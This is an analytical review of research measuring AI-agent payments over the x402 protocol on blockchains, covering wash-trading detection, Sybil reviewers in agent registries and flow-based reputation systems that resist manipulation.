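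Nobody keeps an official register of facilitators, so any list needs checking. Ling et al. combined a commercial index from the data company Allium with a list from x402scan, a public explorer of x402 activity. The two agreed on 29 of the 30 facilitators, and the other handled less than 0.01% of settlements. This suggests the lists cover the well-known facilitators, but both could miss one that never advertised, or a seller that submits its customers' authorisations itself. You et al. attributed 97.8% of the authorisations they could decode to listed facilitators, close to the census's 97.5%, but they also relied on x402scan's list.

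*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the stablecoin issuer Circle, keeps an authorisation event if a known facilitator submitted it or if the money went to a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue. This rule catches payments to catalogued sellers through unknown facilitators, but it may also include unrelated transfers to those sellers. It misses payments in which both the facilitator and the seller are unknown.

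Some newer payments can be recognised because they use Permit2, a contract that moves tokens for holders who have approved it, and pass through one of two intermediary contracts built specifically for x402. Ramji and colleagues accept these payments without consulting any list, and use them to find more facilitators. The census treated the ERC-3009 transfer as the only settlement method within the x402 specification on Base, so it did not count these payments. Its $772.1 million is therefore a ceiling only for x402 payments made by ERC-3009 transfer.

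Other payments never appear individually on the ledger. With Gateway, a service run by Circle, a buyer deposits USDC once and then signs authorisations off the blockchain. Gateway adds up the resulting balance changes and Circle settles them in bulk, which makes payments far below a cent affordable. Because the public record does not contain the individual payments, it cannot be used to identify who made them. Netting could especially help an operator who fakes demand, because payments around a closed loop of wallets within one batch would cancel out.

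### Why the count on Solana is coarser

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* that on Solana the buyer signs a complete transaction containing an ordinary token transfer, rather than an authorisation for the token contract to check and log. The facilitator adds its own signature as fee payer and submits the transaction. The payer is the owner who authorised the transfer, but the money leaves that owner's separate token account, so an analyst has to map token accounts back to wallets before building a graph.

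Solana has no equivalent of the AuthorizationUsed event, so the facilitator list is the only way to identify settlements there. Ling and colleagues count every USDC transfer whose fee payer is one of 15 listed facilitators, and get 49.5 million settlements worth $9.0 million. This total includes any transfers that were not settlements but whose fees those facilitators paid, so they call it an upper bound for the listed facilitators and do not add it to the figures for Base.

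They looked for obvious contamination and found little. A facilitator's own address was the payer or recipient in 0.307% of the transfers, and 0.0056% were transfers from an address to itself. But an unrelated transfer that a facilitator sponsored for a customer would pass both checks. Ramji and colleagues require the fee payer to differ from the owner of the funds, which excludes wallets that pay their own fees, and also rely on lists of facilitators and sellers.

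### From an address to an agent

In an agent registry that follows ERC-8004, an agent can declare a wallet at which it receives payment. Trying to link an address to a named agent by matching payments to these declared wallets usually fails, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an empirical study of these registries, explains in detail why.

When a buyer pays a declared wallet directly, the analyst can look up which agents had declared it. The lookup must use the declarations in force at the payment's block, because agents can change their wallets. If only one agent had declared the wallet at that block, the analyst attributes the payment to that agent. If several had, the transfer doesn't show which one earned the money.

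*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found a harder problem in the reviews that cite a payment. On Base, 669 reviews include the one-time number of an x402 authorisation, which identifies a single settlement. For 668 of these reviews, the money went to the same address, an escrow contract of the Agent Commerce Protocol, through which clients hire agents. The contract holds each client's money until the work is done and then pays the provider.

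The trail breaks at three points:

- All jobs pay into the same contract, so the recipient's address does not distinguish one agent from another.
- The deposit carries no job number. The contract later logs that a job has its funding, but that entry does not refer to the deposit.
- When the contract releases the money, it does log a job number and the provider's address. But providers need not use the wallets they declared in the registry, and the study found no overlap between the two sets of addresses.

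An analyst could try to match deposits to jobs by client, amount and time. That might work for a client who places one unusual order, but agents often repeat the same payment. In 20-second slices of the sample that You and colleagues examined, 40.1% of authorisations matched at least one other in payer, payee and amount, with overlapping validity periods. If a client opened several jobs at the same price within a minute, nobody could tell the deposits apart.

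A payment can be clearly linked to an agent only if it went directly to a wallet that no other agent had declared at the time. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counts only these direct payments when it estimates how much agents earn, so its figure for each agent is a minimum. To judge whether reviews rest on real purchases, the study uses a looser test, checking whether the reviewer had ever authorised a payment of any amount to anyone through the same payment method. A reviewer who had never done so cannot have paid the reviewed agent this way, but one who had may have bought from somebody else, so passing the test is only weak evidence of a relevant purchase. The study counts all authorisation events for this test because including too many payments can only make reviewers look better supported than they are.

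The paying side has the same difficulty. Ramji and colleagues note that when several agents spend from one treasury address, the ledger combines their histories, so they look like one buyer with mixed tastes. They suggest giving each agent its own key, which would separate the histories but also make one operator's agents look like independent customers.

### A payer is an address

The analyst recovers an address that authorised a payment, but that address may not correspond to a single private key. Wang and colleagues note that x402 on Base also accepts signatures from smart-contract wallets, in which a program decides which signatures are valid. Several people or machines may be able to spend from such a wallet.

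The payment record doesn't show whether an AI, a script or a person signed. Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share from behaviour, using the $25.62 million of payments left after removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Under the permissive test, a payer counted as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments and the amounts varied and averaged less than a dollar. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either joined a public agent registry or paid more than one seller. The estimated share was 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict one.

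These figures depend on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts pay the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may have a single purpose and would fail the tests. A simple script could just as easily pass both tests by buying differently priced data from two sellers every day for several months.

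## Tracing where agent wallets get their money and where it goes

An x402 settlement shows money going from a payer to a seller. To judge whether the two are independent, an analyst also needs to trace who funded the payer's wallet and what the seller did with the money, and those transfers are on the ledger too. If a seller sends its takings back to the address that funded its customers, the sales have brought in no outside money, however many customers there seem to be.

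### Tests for fake trading on older markets

In wash trading, one party, or several acting together, buys and sells the same asset so that a market looks busy. Under the US regulatory definition, these trades look like purchases and sales but leave the trader with no market risk and an unchanged position. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) turns this definition into a program that searches for groups of accounts whose trades cancel out.

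For each token, Victor and Weintraud's program draws an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. It then finds groups of accounts in which every account can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Such loops can arise by chance, so Victor and Weintraud kept only groups that appeared at least 100 times. The program adds up what each account in a group bought and sold within an hour, a day or a week, then drops the latest trades one at a time until every account's net change is at most 1% of the average trade. If one account buys 100 tokens from another and sells 99.5 back, both trades count as wash trades. The program found $159 million in wash trades on two Ethereum exchanges, which Victor and Weintraud regard as a lower bound because they set strict thresholds.

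In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for similar loops in the trading of NFTs, tokens that each represent a single item, such as a digital artwork. They found loops for 905,562 NFTs, but only 13,156 remained after they removed exchanges and other services, smart contracts, and loops in which nobody had paid anything. They then looked for further evidence that the accounts in a loop were working together, and most of it came from tracing money. In 56.79% of the cases, one account had funded the group before the trading and one had collected its money afterwards.

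Research on airdrops also uses the timing of transactions. An airdrop gives away tokens to many addresses, and some people create thousands of Sybil addresses to collect more than their share. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern as a star, in which one central address sends fee money to many others. Each of these addresses completes the steps to qualify for the airdrop soon after it receives the money, and has little other history. The paper's model uses the times of these events, the amounts, and the connections up to two transfers away. In a test on 193,701 addresses, 23,240 of them labelled as Sybil, it scored above 0.9 on every accuracy measure used.

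That score is partly circular. Analysts at the exchange Binance had picked the suspected addresses by manual review and clustering and taken back their rewards. They then counted an address as confirmed if its owner did not appeal or lost the appeal. A model can therefore score well by reproducing the analysts' idea of what a Sybil address looks like.

### Why honest agents fail most of these tests

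Ling and colleagues sort the signs from this older work into six groups. An honest agent can easily show most of them:

| Sign | In fake trading | Among honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| One party on both sides | An account trades with itself, or one funder supplies both traders | A company funds all its clients' agent wallets from one treasury |
| Closed loop | Accounts trade among themselves and end where they began | No obvious reason for it |
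| No economic substance | The same capital goes round and none leaves | No obvious reason for it |
| Odd amounts | A script trades identical or round sums | A service charges $0.001 for every call |
| Coordinated timing | Wallets start together and act at regular intervals | A firm launches fifty agents on one morning and runs them on a schedule |
| Exclusivity | Wallets use one venue and avoid outsiders | An agent built for one task pays one service |

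An analyst cannot run some market tests on a settlement, because it has no order book or competing price to compare with. She also cannot see whether the goods come back, as she can when an NFT returns to its first owner.

Ling and colleagues therefore use value closure as their main test, checking whether the money ends up with anyone outside the linked group. A seller in an ordinary sale has no reason to send the proceeds to whoever funded its customers. If the proceeds do go there, someone chose to make an additional transfer.

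### The census as an algorithm

The census covers 136.7 million settlements on Base over 280 days, with each payer taken from the token contract's log. It works roughly like this:

1. Draw a graph of USDC transfers with three kinds of edge: settlements from payers to sellers, funding transfers into payers' wallets, and sweeps, which are transfers out of a seller's address.
2. Take the hubs, the addresses that receive most of the settlements, and look up who funded each of their payers.
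3. If a hub's payers trace back to one funder that sends money to hardly anyone else, put the funder, the payers and the hub in one cluster.
4. Never merge addresses because they share an exchange, a bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains), a facilitator's address or any other service with customers all over the network.
5. Merge batches of addresses that share an improbable ending. Software can generate keys until an address ends in chosen characters. Addresses on Base use 16 symbols, so a random one has a particular six-character ending about once in 16.8 million tries.
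6. Assign each settlement to a class.

A settlement is *fictitious* if the payer and payee are the same address, or if it belongs to a completely closed cluster, whose wallets pay only their own hub and whose money never leaves. It is *internal* if the payer and payee share a cluster that is not completely closed. Every other settlement is *unattributed*, which means only that the rules found no link between the two parties.

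In the five-address example, A funded B and C, which each paid D 50 cents, and D sent a dollar back to A. The algorithm would put A, B, C and D in one cluster. E also paid D, and because that money crossed the cluster's boundary, the payments from B and C count as internal. E's payment is unattributed. Without E, the cluster would be closed and the payments from B and C would count as fictitious.

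The census came out as follows:

| Class | Settlements | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.86 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.42 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.84 million | 29.09% |

The fictitious class is the most reliable because it hardly depends on clustering. Self-payments make up 20.13% of all settlements, and a self-payment moves no money regardless of who owns the wallet. Three wallets made 98% of these self-payments, 27.1 million in total, during a campaign in November 2025. Four completely closed clusters account for the rest of the class, about 1% of all settlements.

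### How much independent demand is left

Ling and colleagues put the value of independent demand between $187,861 and $20.26 million. The upper figure includes everything outside the fictitious class, even internal settlements that may not be independent demand. Without any internal settlements, it would be $12.84 million.

The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue. Those sellers received $13.26 million in total, so almost 99% of their x402 income came from their own addresses or from wallets in their own clusters.

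Even the lower figure could be too high, because a buyer and a seller with no detected link may still be connected. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any real service that never joined the catalogue. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base lead to only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

A careful operator's fake sales would also end up in the unattributed class. The three self-paying wallets got their first money from two exchange wallets, and the algorithm correctly did not merge them through the exchanges. If they had paid a fourth wallet instead of themselves, and that wallet had sent its receipts to an exchange, the algorithm would have had no funding link to use. The 27.1 million payments would probably have counted as unattributed and more than doubled the class.

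La Morgia and colleagues had the same problem with NFTs. In 737 cases, exchanges had funded the traders. They detected 2,777 cases only by testing for an account that collected the group's money at the end, and they suspect that exchanges funded those traders too. An operator who uses exchanges for both funding and collection defeats both tests. Alternatively, the operator could send a few cents from the funding address to each of several hundred strangers, so that the address no longer looks dedicated to one fleet.

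### A cluster of 337 wallets

The largest internal cluster consists of a funder, 337 payer wallets and a hub. The funder put in $10,000 and gave the wallets identical sums of $50 or $40. The wallets then made 31,551,433 payments to the hub, or 23.08% of all settlements on Base, and paid no outside seller. The hub received $415,765 and returned $408,848 (98.34%) to the funder.

The average payment was about 1.3 cents, so $50 would cover about 3,800 payments. The average wallet made about 93,600, so it must have needed at least 25 times its starting money. If the $10,000 was the only outside capital, each dollar passed through the hub about 42 times. The wallets also received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another.

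All but $6,917 of the hub's receipts went back to the funder. Because that remainder went elsewhere, the census classifies the cluster's payments as internal rather than fictitious. Ling and colleagues make no claims about the operator's intent or any business it may have off the blockchain.

The ratio of a cluster's total settlements to those that end outside it shows how much the total overstates the cluster's outside trade. The next-largest cluster made 29.5 million settlements, of which 272,779 ended outside, a ratio of about 108. In another cluster, four payers made almost all of the 8.9 million settlements, and only 1,139 ended outside, a ratio of about 7,800.

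Most of the network consists of similar stars, each with many payers around one recipient. Ling and colleagues found them with label propagation, in which every address starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the label that accounts for most of the settlements among its neighbours. The 20 largest stars carry 93% of all settlements. Among the 40 largest hubs, the typical pair shares no payers, and money rarely flows both ways between two addresses.

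A star of payments, in which many wallets pay one hub, is not suspicious by itself, since a water company's customers pay it in the same pattern. In the cluster of 337 wallets, the wallets that pay the hub also received their funding from a single source, as in airdrop fraud. Solana may have a similar pattern on a larger scale. One address there supplied the first funds of 56.59% of the 227,133 payers, and one recipient took 64.52% of the settlements. But that funder could be a custodian with many clients.

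### When a custodian's books look the same

A serious weakness of value closure is that real customers may be paying outside the transaction graph. Suppose a company sells web data to people who pay a monthly subscription by card. It gives each customer's agent a wallet and funds the wallets from its treasury. Whenever an agent looks something up, its wallet pays the company's hub one cent. Each evening the hub returns the day's receipts to the treasury, which tops up the wallets. The company pays its suppliers by bank transfer.

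The company provides a real service to real customers, but the ledger shows a dedicated funder, a fleet of wallets, a hub, and circulating money. Nothing on the blockchain would show that the settlements are the company's bookkeeping rather than an operator buying from himself.

Ling and colleagues accept this, which is why they call the class internal rather than fake. They compare it to a payment processor's internal ledger, whose entries nobody counts as sales by merchants. The comparison supports the conclusion that the payments of 337 such wallets are not evidence of 337 independent customers, though it doesn't show that there are no customers.

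They are less careful in one summary, which describes 84.98% of the count as "operators settling among their own addresses". That figure combines the fictitious and internal classes, but their definition of an internal cluster does not require a single controller. The same objection applies to the four closed clusters in the fictitious class. If the company in the example never sent money from its hub to an outsider, its payments would also count as fictitious in the census.

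The algorithm could also go wrong when no custodian is involved. A firm whose fifty agents all buy from one unrelated supplier has a dedicated funder as well, so step 3 might put the supplier in the firm's cluster.

Ling and colleagues looked for other evidence to see how much depends on shared funding alone. The three largest internal clusters contain 51.18% of all settlements, and each has at least one more sign of a link. In the cluster of 337 wallets, money went back to the funder. In another, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day, and in the third, repayment followed funding within 16 seconds. If all the other internal clusters were independent trade, the combined share of the two classes would fall from 84.98% to 72.38%. Removing only the largest cluster would lower it to 61.90%, and making both changes would lower it to 49.3%.

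The range of 72.38% to 84.98% accounts for one kind of error, in which the payers and the hub share a funder but are otherwise unrelated. It does not account for the subscription company, which would also return money to its treasury and might well open most of its wallets on launch day. More signs like these would strengthen the evidence that the payments are internal, but not that they are fake.

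The research company Four Pillars examined 2.10 million payments from the second half of January 2026 on Polygon, another network that carries x402 payments, and found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of them. Of all the payments, 99.99% were for exactly one cent and went to the same address, which handles payments for agents that collect data from social media. The activity collapsed on 1 February. Four Pillars concluded that it could be heavy real use or an attempt to inflate statistics, and that blockchain data alone was not enough to tell which.

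The analysis covers the payments but not where the 30 wallets got their money or what the recipient did with it. Tracing those transfers might reveal whether the money moves in a loop. The operator's server logs and customer invoices would be more useful, because they could show whether anyone outside had ordered the data.

### Other attempts to count real payments

Several companies have published totals that exclude suspicious payments, but their results differ because they use different rules to exclude them. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. The protocol's website reported $24 million, blockchain data gave about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after the data company Artemis filtered out wash trades. Levine works for a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies.

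Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses Artemis data too and gives an adjusted total for x402. The table compares it with the census and with the measurement that Hodge published for TRM Labs in September 2026:

| Source | Coverage | Payments removed | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | Fictitious | $20.26 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | Fictitious and internal | $12.84 million |
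| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | Self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.62 million |
| Visa | Mostly the same three networks, May 2025 to April 2026 | Identified wash trades and tests | $15.0 million |

Hodge and the census each removed about half of the value they started with, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hodge removed about $27 million, and self-payments on Base total roughly $23 million in the census, so the two may agree mainly because both removed the same self-payments.

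They would treat the cluster of 337 wallets very differently. It has far more than two payers and its hub has far more than ten, so if Hodge counted each address as a buyer, the cluster's payments to the hub would pass all three screens as likely commerce. TRM also has a commercial interest, since it sells tracing tools and Hodge ends by calling for closer monitoring of agent payments.

The Artemis filter looks for wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money around in a circle. According to Four Pillars, Artemis keeps the details secret so that projects cannot evade the filter, which also prevents outsiders from checking it. The filter classed about 2.2 million payments on Polygon as real in the same two weeks of January, so it must have accepted most of those from the 30 wallets. Visa's adjusted total still contains 109.6 million transactions, compared with 20.5 million unattributed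 settlements in the census. Even with Solana and Polygon included, the filter has probably kept many payments that would count as internal in the census.

### What it costs to manufacture a settlement

The dollar totals are modest, but an operator can generate a very large number of settlements at little cost. Signing an authorisation is free, the facilitator pays the network fee, and the operator gets the money back if it owns the seller. In November 2025, there were 64.3 million settlements on Base, while the number of paying addresses fell from 175,234 in October to 118,764.

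Ling and colleagues estimated that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,583 in network fees, or about a quarter of a cent each, with a plausible range of $96,000 to $554,000. They based this on 39 receipts from one day in June. A larger sample of 612 receipts, spread across facilitators and months, gave an estimate of $142,996. The second estimate is probably more accurate, because fees were lower in November and December 2025, when most of the settlements took place.

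Faking trades on older markets cost traders money. Victor and Weintraud calculated that the wash trades they found incurred $478,134 in exchange fees, or 0.3% of the trades' value. Traders accept such costs when the reward is larger. La Morgia and colleagues describe a case on LooksRare, an NFT marketplace that gave out tokens in proportion to trading volume. Two accounts traded the same NFT eight times in under an hour and made about $1.1 million after fees. Wash trades made up 84.79% of the volume on LooksRare but only 0.49% on OpenSea, which had no such reward scheme.

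Attention can also be a reward. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) studied 707 meme coins, tokens based on internet jokes, whose price had more than doubled within three months. They found signs of manipulation, such as wash trading, in 82.6% of them. For x402, Ling and colleagues point to public indexes that rank services by number of payments, and to tokens whose promoters cite high payment counts. These give operators a reason to inflate payment counts, but are not evidence that any particular operator did so.

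Settlements are no longer always free. Coinbase says its facilitator now handles 1,000 blockchain transactions a month for free and charges $0.001 for each one after that. At that price, settling the payments from the 337 wallets would cost about $31,500, more than four times the $6,917 that left the loop. The fee took effect on 1 January 2026, and the largest sustained fall in daily settlements began that day. Some of the big fleets were shutting down that month anyway, and Ling and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes.

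A fee per payment also affects honest sellers. A seller that charges a tenth of a cent for a weather forecast would lose all of it to the facilitator, but could avoid this by settling many payments in one batch.

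## Fake reviewers in agent reputation systems, and ratings that make them costly

An operator can fake both customers and reviews. On Base, posting a review in an agent registry costs about a quarter of a cent, roughly as much as a fake settlement, and the reviewing wallet needs no stablecoins. A review reveals more than a payment because it identifies the agent and gives a score. But a hundred good reviews from a hundred addresses still don't show how many people wrote them.

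### One review is often enough

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, another network that keeps account balances. It covers every registration and review from the registries' launch in late January or early February 2026 to 13 May.

The registries' one rule against self-review is that the contract rejects a review from any address that owns the agent or has the owner's authorisation to manage it. The owner can get round this by creating a new address, sending it a little money for fees and reviewing from there. The contract requires no deposit, registration or proof of purchase from the new address.

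The built-in summary of an agent's reviews is a plain average, and the contract accepts almost any number as a score. To move an agent with n reviews averaging m to a target τ, an attacker submits a single review of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

If an agent has nine reviews averaging 80, a tenth review of 230 raises the average to 95. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. In the study, the median cost of moving an agent's score across a threshold of 90 was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent on Base with attributable payments had received at least $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

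Applications do not have to use the plain average. ERC-8004 is open to Sybil attacks, as the standard itself states, and applications are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that would help them choose do not exist yet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a median or trimmed mean, which would keep a single absurd score from dominating but would not stop a group of wallets. The average rated agent on Base has about four reviews, so five new wallets could control its median for about 1.4 cents in review fees, plus the cost of funding the wallets.

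### Tracing reviewers to a shared funder

To estimate how many reviewers were Sybil identities, the study traced each reviewer's first funder, counting only transfers of ether or, on BNB Smart Chain, BNB. If A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, then B and C belong to one tree with A at its root. Trees extend across networks, so two reviewers are linked if the same address first funded one on Ethereum and the other on Base. The study ignored funders that were smart contracts, flagged reviewers who shared a tree, and recalculated every agent's score without their reviews.

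| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid review | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A "valid" review here is one from a reviewer who was not flagged. Another table in the study gives slightly different shares for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%).

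### Strangers can share a funder

The rule will wrongly group strangers whose first funds came from the same exchange. Ignoring smart contracts does not prevent this, because exchanges usually pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses, and the study describes no step that removes those addresses.

Platforms that set up wallets for new users could cause the same error. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. The study says that a platform can register and distribute identities without running the agents. If a platform also sent its users a little ether to start with, the rule would flag all of its reviewers as one Sybil group. The study doesn't describe a filter for this case either.

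Other evidence could show that a group with a shared funder is coordinated. An appendix to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* gives such evidence for one group on each network, and its implications for the three results are very different.

On BNB Smart Chain, twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. They gave a score of 70 in 73.2% of these reviews. The reviewers are unlikely to be unrelated customers of one exchange, and they wrote 74% of all reviews on the network, so the finding that flagged reviewers wrote most of the reviews is solid. But they reviewed only 7% of the rated agents, so the claim that 77.9% of rated agents have no valid review depends mostly on the other 25 flagged reviewers.

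On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 reviews of three agents. The study's figures imply that each reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each, and 88.9% of the scores were 100. This is suspicious, but the group wrote only 7% of the flagged reviews. Flagged reviewers wrote about three reviews each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. The lower number could fit either disposable wallets or ordinary customers.

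On Base, eighty wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. Fifty-six of the eighty made eight transactions, then ten consecutive reviews, and then stopped. This is the study's best evidence of one program running many wallets, but it does not support the 90.6% figure, because a smart contract funded these wallets and the flagging rule excludes that link.

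The study also reports that the largest groups reused the same scores and labels. But it gives no error rate for the flag, and one comparison suggests that the flag may catch nearly every reviewer on Base. Of the 770 reviews there that cite a proof of payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews that cite no evidence. The study concludes that a cited payment means little because nobody checks it, but 669 of the 770 reviews cite an x402 authorisation, and almost all of those match real deposits in the escrow contract discussed earlier. Some reviewers may have cited other people's payments, which an analyst could check by comparing each payer with the reviewer. Or the flag may include many real customers who share a funder.

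There is better evidence that most reviews on Base did not come from paying customers. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever authorised a signed USDC transfer of the kind x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. Of the rated agents, 11,800 had no registration file, so a client would have found no description of their services. Programs probably wrote most of these reviews, though not necessarily to deceive anyone. Common labels on Base include "trustscore" and "contractrisk", and if an honest risk-scoring service rated every agent from several wallets, those wallets would also share a funder. It is safer to read 90.6% as the share of reviewers linked by funding than as the share who are fake.

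### Limiting influence without identifying anyone

Because it is hard to tell which reviewers are fake, some researchers try to limit what fake ones can achieve. A registry could require every reviewer to prove a purchase, but an operator can buy from its own agent and lose only the network fee. The operator loses the full payment only if the money goes to somebody else.

*MeritRank* (2022) calls a reputation system "Sybil tolerant" if it limits the gains from fake identities instead of trying to exclude them. One way to do this is to personalise ratings. The system starts from the participant who requests the ratings and gives a positive score only to those it can reach through recorded dealings. A group of wallets that deal only with one another gets no score, however large it is.

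*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) applies a related idea to x402 payments but starts from wallets with an established reputation. Its method, TraceRank, gives some wallets a seed score based on outside evidence, such as trading records or social media activity, and starts all others at zero. A service's score is its own seed plus a fixed fraction of the average score of its payers, with more weight for larger and more recent payments. Ten thousand new wallets with no reputation therefore add nothing to a service's score.

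Because the ranking averages payers' scores, a service with only one payer receives the same fraction of that payer's score whether the payment was one cent or $1,000. An attacker with access to one reputable wallet could therefore promote a service very cheaply. An attacker could also pay a rival from wallets with no reputation to lower the average score of its payers. Shi and Joo leave tests of the ranking to future work.

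### A rating based on the buyer's own payments

Anduin, a rating system by Ramji and colleagues, starts from the buyer's own payments, so it doesn't need an outside judgement of who is reputable. Their employer, Circle, has a commercial interest in showing that agents can shop safely with its stablecoin.

Anduin draws a graph with buyers on one side and service providers on the other, linked by the amounts paid. To rate a provider that a buyer has never used, it looks for three-link routes from the buyer to a provider the buyer has already paid, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to the new provider, which that customer has paid.

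An attacker can add links to this graph at very different costs:

- A payment from the attacker's wallet to the attacker's own service costs only the network fee, because the attacker keeps the money.
- A payment from the attacker's wallet to an outside provider costs the full amount plus the fee.
- The attacker cannot fabricate a payment from an honest buyer, because only the buyer can sign it.

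Anduin uses the second and third facts to limit the attacker. It treats each payment link as a pipe whose width is the amount paid, and rates a provider by the maximum flow, which is the largest flow that can reach the provider from the buyer.

Suppose a buyer has paid an honest provider $10. The attacker's wallet pays that provider $2 and pays the attacker's own service $1,000. The only path from the buyer to the service runs through these payments of $10, $2 and $1,000, and the smallest limits the service's rating to $2. An honest rival has three customers, each of whom has paid the same provider $5 and the rival $1. Each customer contributes $1 to the rival's rating, for a total of $3.

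| Way of rating a provider | Honest rival | Attacker with one wallet | Attacker splitting the same sums among 200 wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shared customers | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| Money from shared customers | $3 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Maximum flow | $3 | $2 | $2 |

The attacker easily wins under either simple rule. Under maximum flow, splitting the money among more wallets makes no difference, and the attacker would have to pay the honest provider more than $3 to overtake the rival.

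Ramji and colleagues prove this in general. Any flow that reaches the attacker's service must pass through the attacker's wallets, and it can enter them only through payments those wallets made to providers the buyer has used. If those payments total m dollars, the rating cannot exceed m. The flow must also leave the buyer through the buyer's own past payments, so it cannot exceed their total. In the example, the service's rating could not exceed $10, even if the attacker paid the honest provider $500.

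The proof assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's service, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect real service. It therefore doesn't cover a seller who serves some customers well and then starts cheating others.

### Accuracy against attack cost

Because the buyer's own spending limits total flow, a buyer who has spent only ten cents may find many candidates tied at a rating of ten cents. Ramji and colleagues therefore tested two looser versions. Summed flow calculates the flow through each shared customer separately, with the buyer's full payments available each time, and adds up the results. Amplified flow multiplies the width of the buyer's pipe to each provider by the number of customers who link that provider to the candidate. In both versions the attacker's rating still cannot exceed m, but the buyer's own spending no longer limits it.

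Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on x402 payments from the 90 days before 21 June 2026. For each buyer, they compared Anduin's ranking with the first new provider the buyer paid in the following 30 days. The rankings had 381 candidates on average. They then added an imaginary service to the graph and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put it at or near the top of every buyer's ranking.

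| Rating rule | Actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money from shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

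Amplified flow did best overall. It was right for only about three fewer buyers than counting shared customers, but taking first place cost an attacker 23 times as much. Plain maximum flow has the strongest guarantee but was seldom right, because it produced ties for 78% of buyers. Total usage looks secure at the top only because an attacker would have to outnumber the leading provider's many payments.

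The attack costs in the table are for the version of amplified flow that uses dollars plus fees, which has an accuracy of 22.8%. Ramji and colleagues highlight 23.6%, but that figure is for a version that uses the logarithm of the amounts paid, so it shouldn't be compared with those costs. They also tried counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider. This raised accuracy to 25.5% and would force an attacker to wait as well as pay, but there is no obvious way to put a price on the waiting.

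The 813 buyers are a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and only 813 of those began with an established provider that was new to them. Some of the 813 may also be wallets run by the same operator, since the study removed self-payments but no other suspicious payments. If one operator's wallets adopt a new provider together, rules based on shared customers will easily predict the later wallets' choices, so the accuracy figures could be too high for independent buyers.

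The test also measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers will do, not whether the provider does good work. Predicting that buyers will use a popular but poor service would count as correct.

Under amplified flow, taking first place on all 813 buyers' lists cost an attacker 20% of the buyers' combined spending, but the share varies widely between buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. A single payment to a popular provider also improves the attacker's rating for all of that provider's customers.

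Even these sums may overstate the attacker's loss, because the attacker receives services in return for paying honest providers. An operator who already buys from them gets some of the required links at no extra cost. The payments also help disguise the wallets, because the census by Ling and colleagues does not count a cluster as fictitious if it buys from outside sellers.

### When a provider the buyer has used is dishonest

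Anduin's guarantees depend on the attacker controlling none of the providers the buyer has already paid. If the attacker owns a provider that received $10 from the buyer, the attacker's wallet can pay that provider $10 and get the money back, so the attacker's other service gets a $10 rating for only the price of the fees. Plain maximum flow at least caps that rating at $10, because the buyer has spent only $10 with the dishonest provider.

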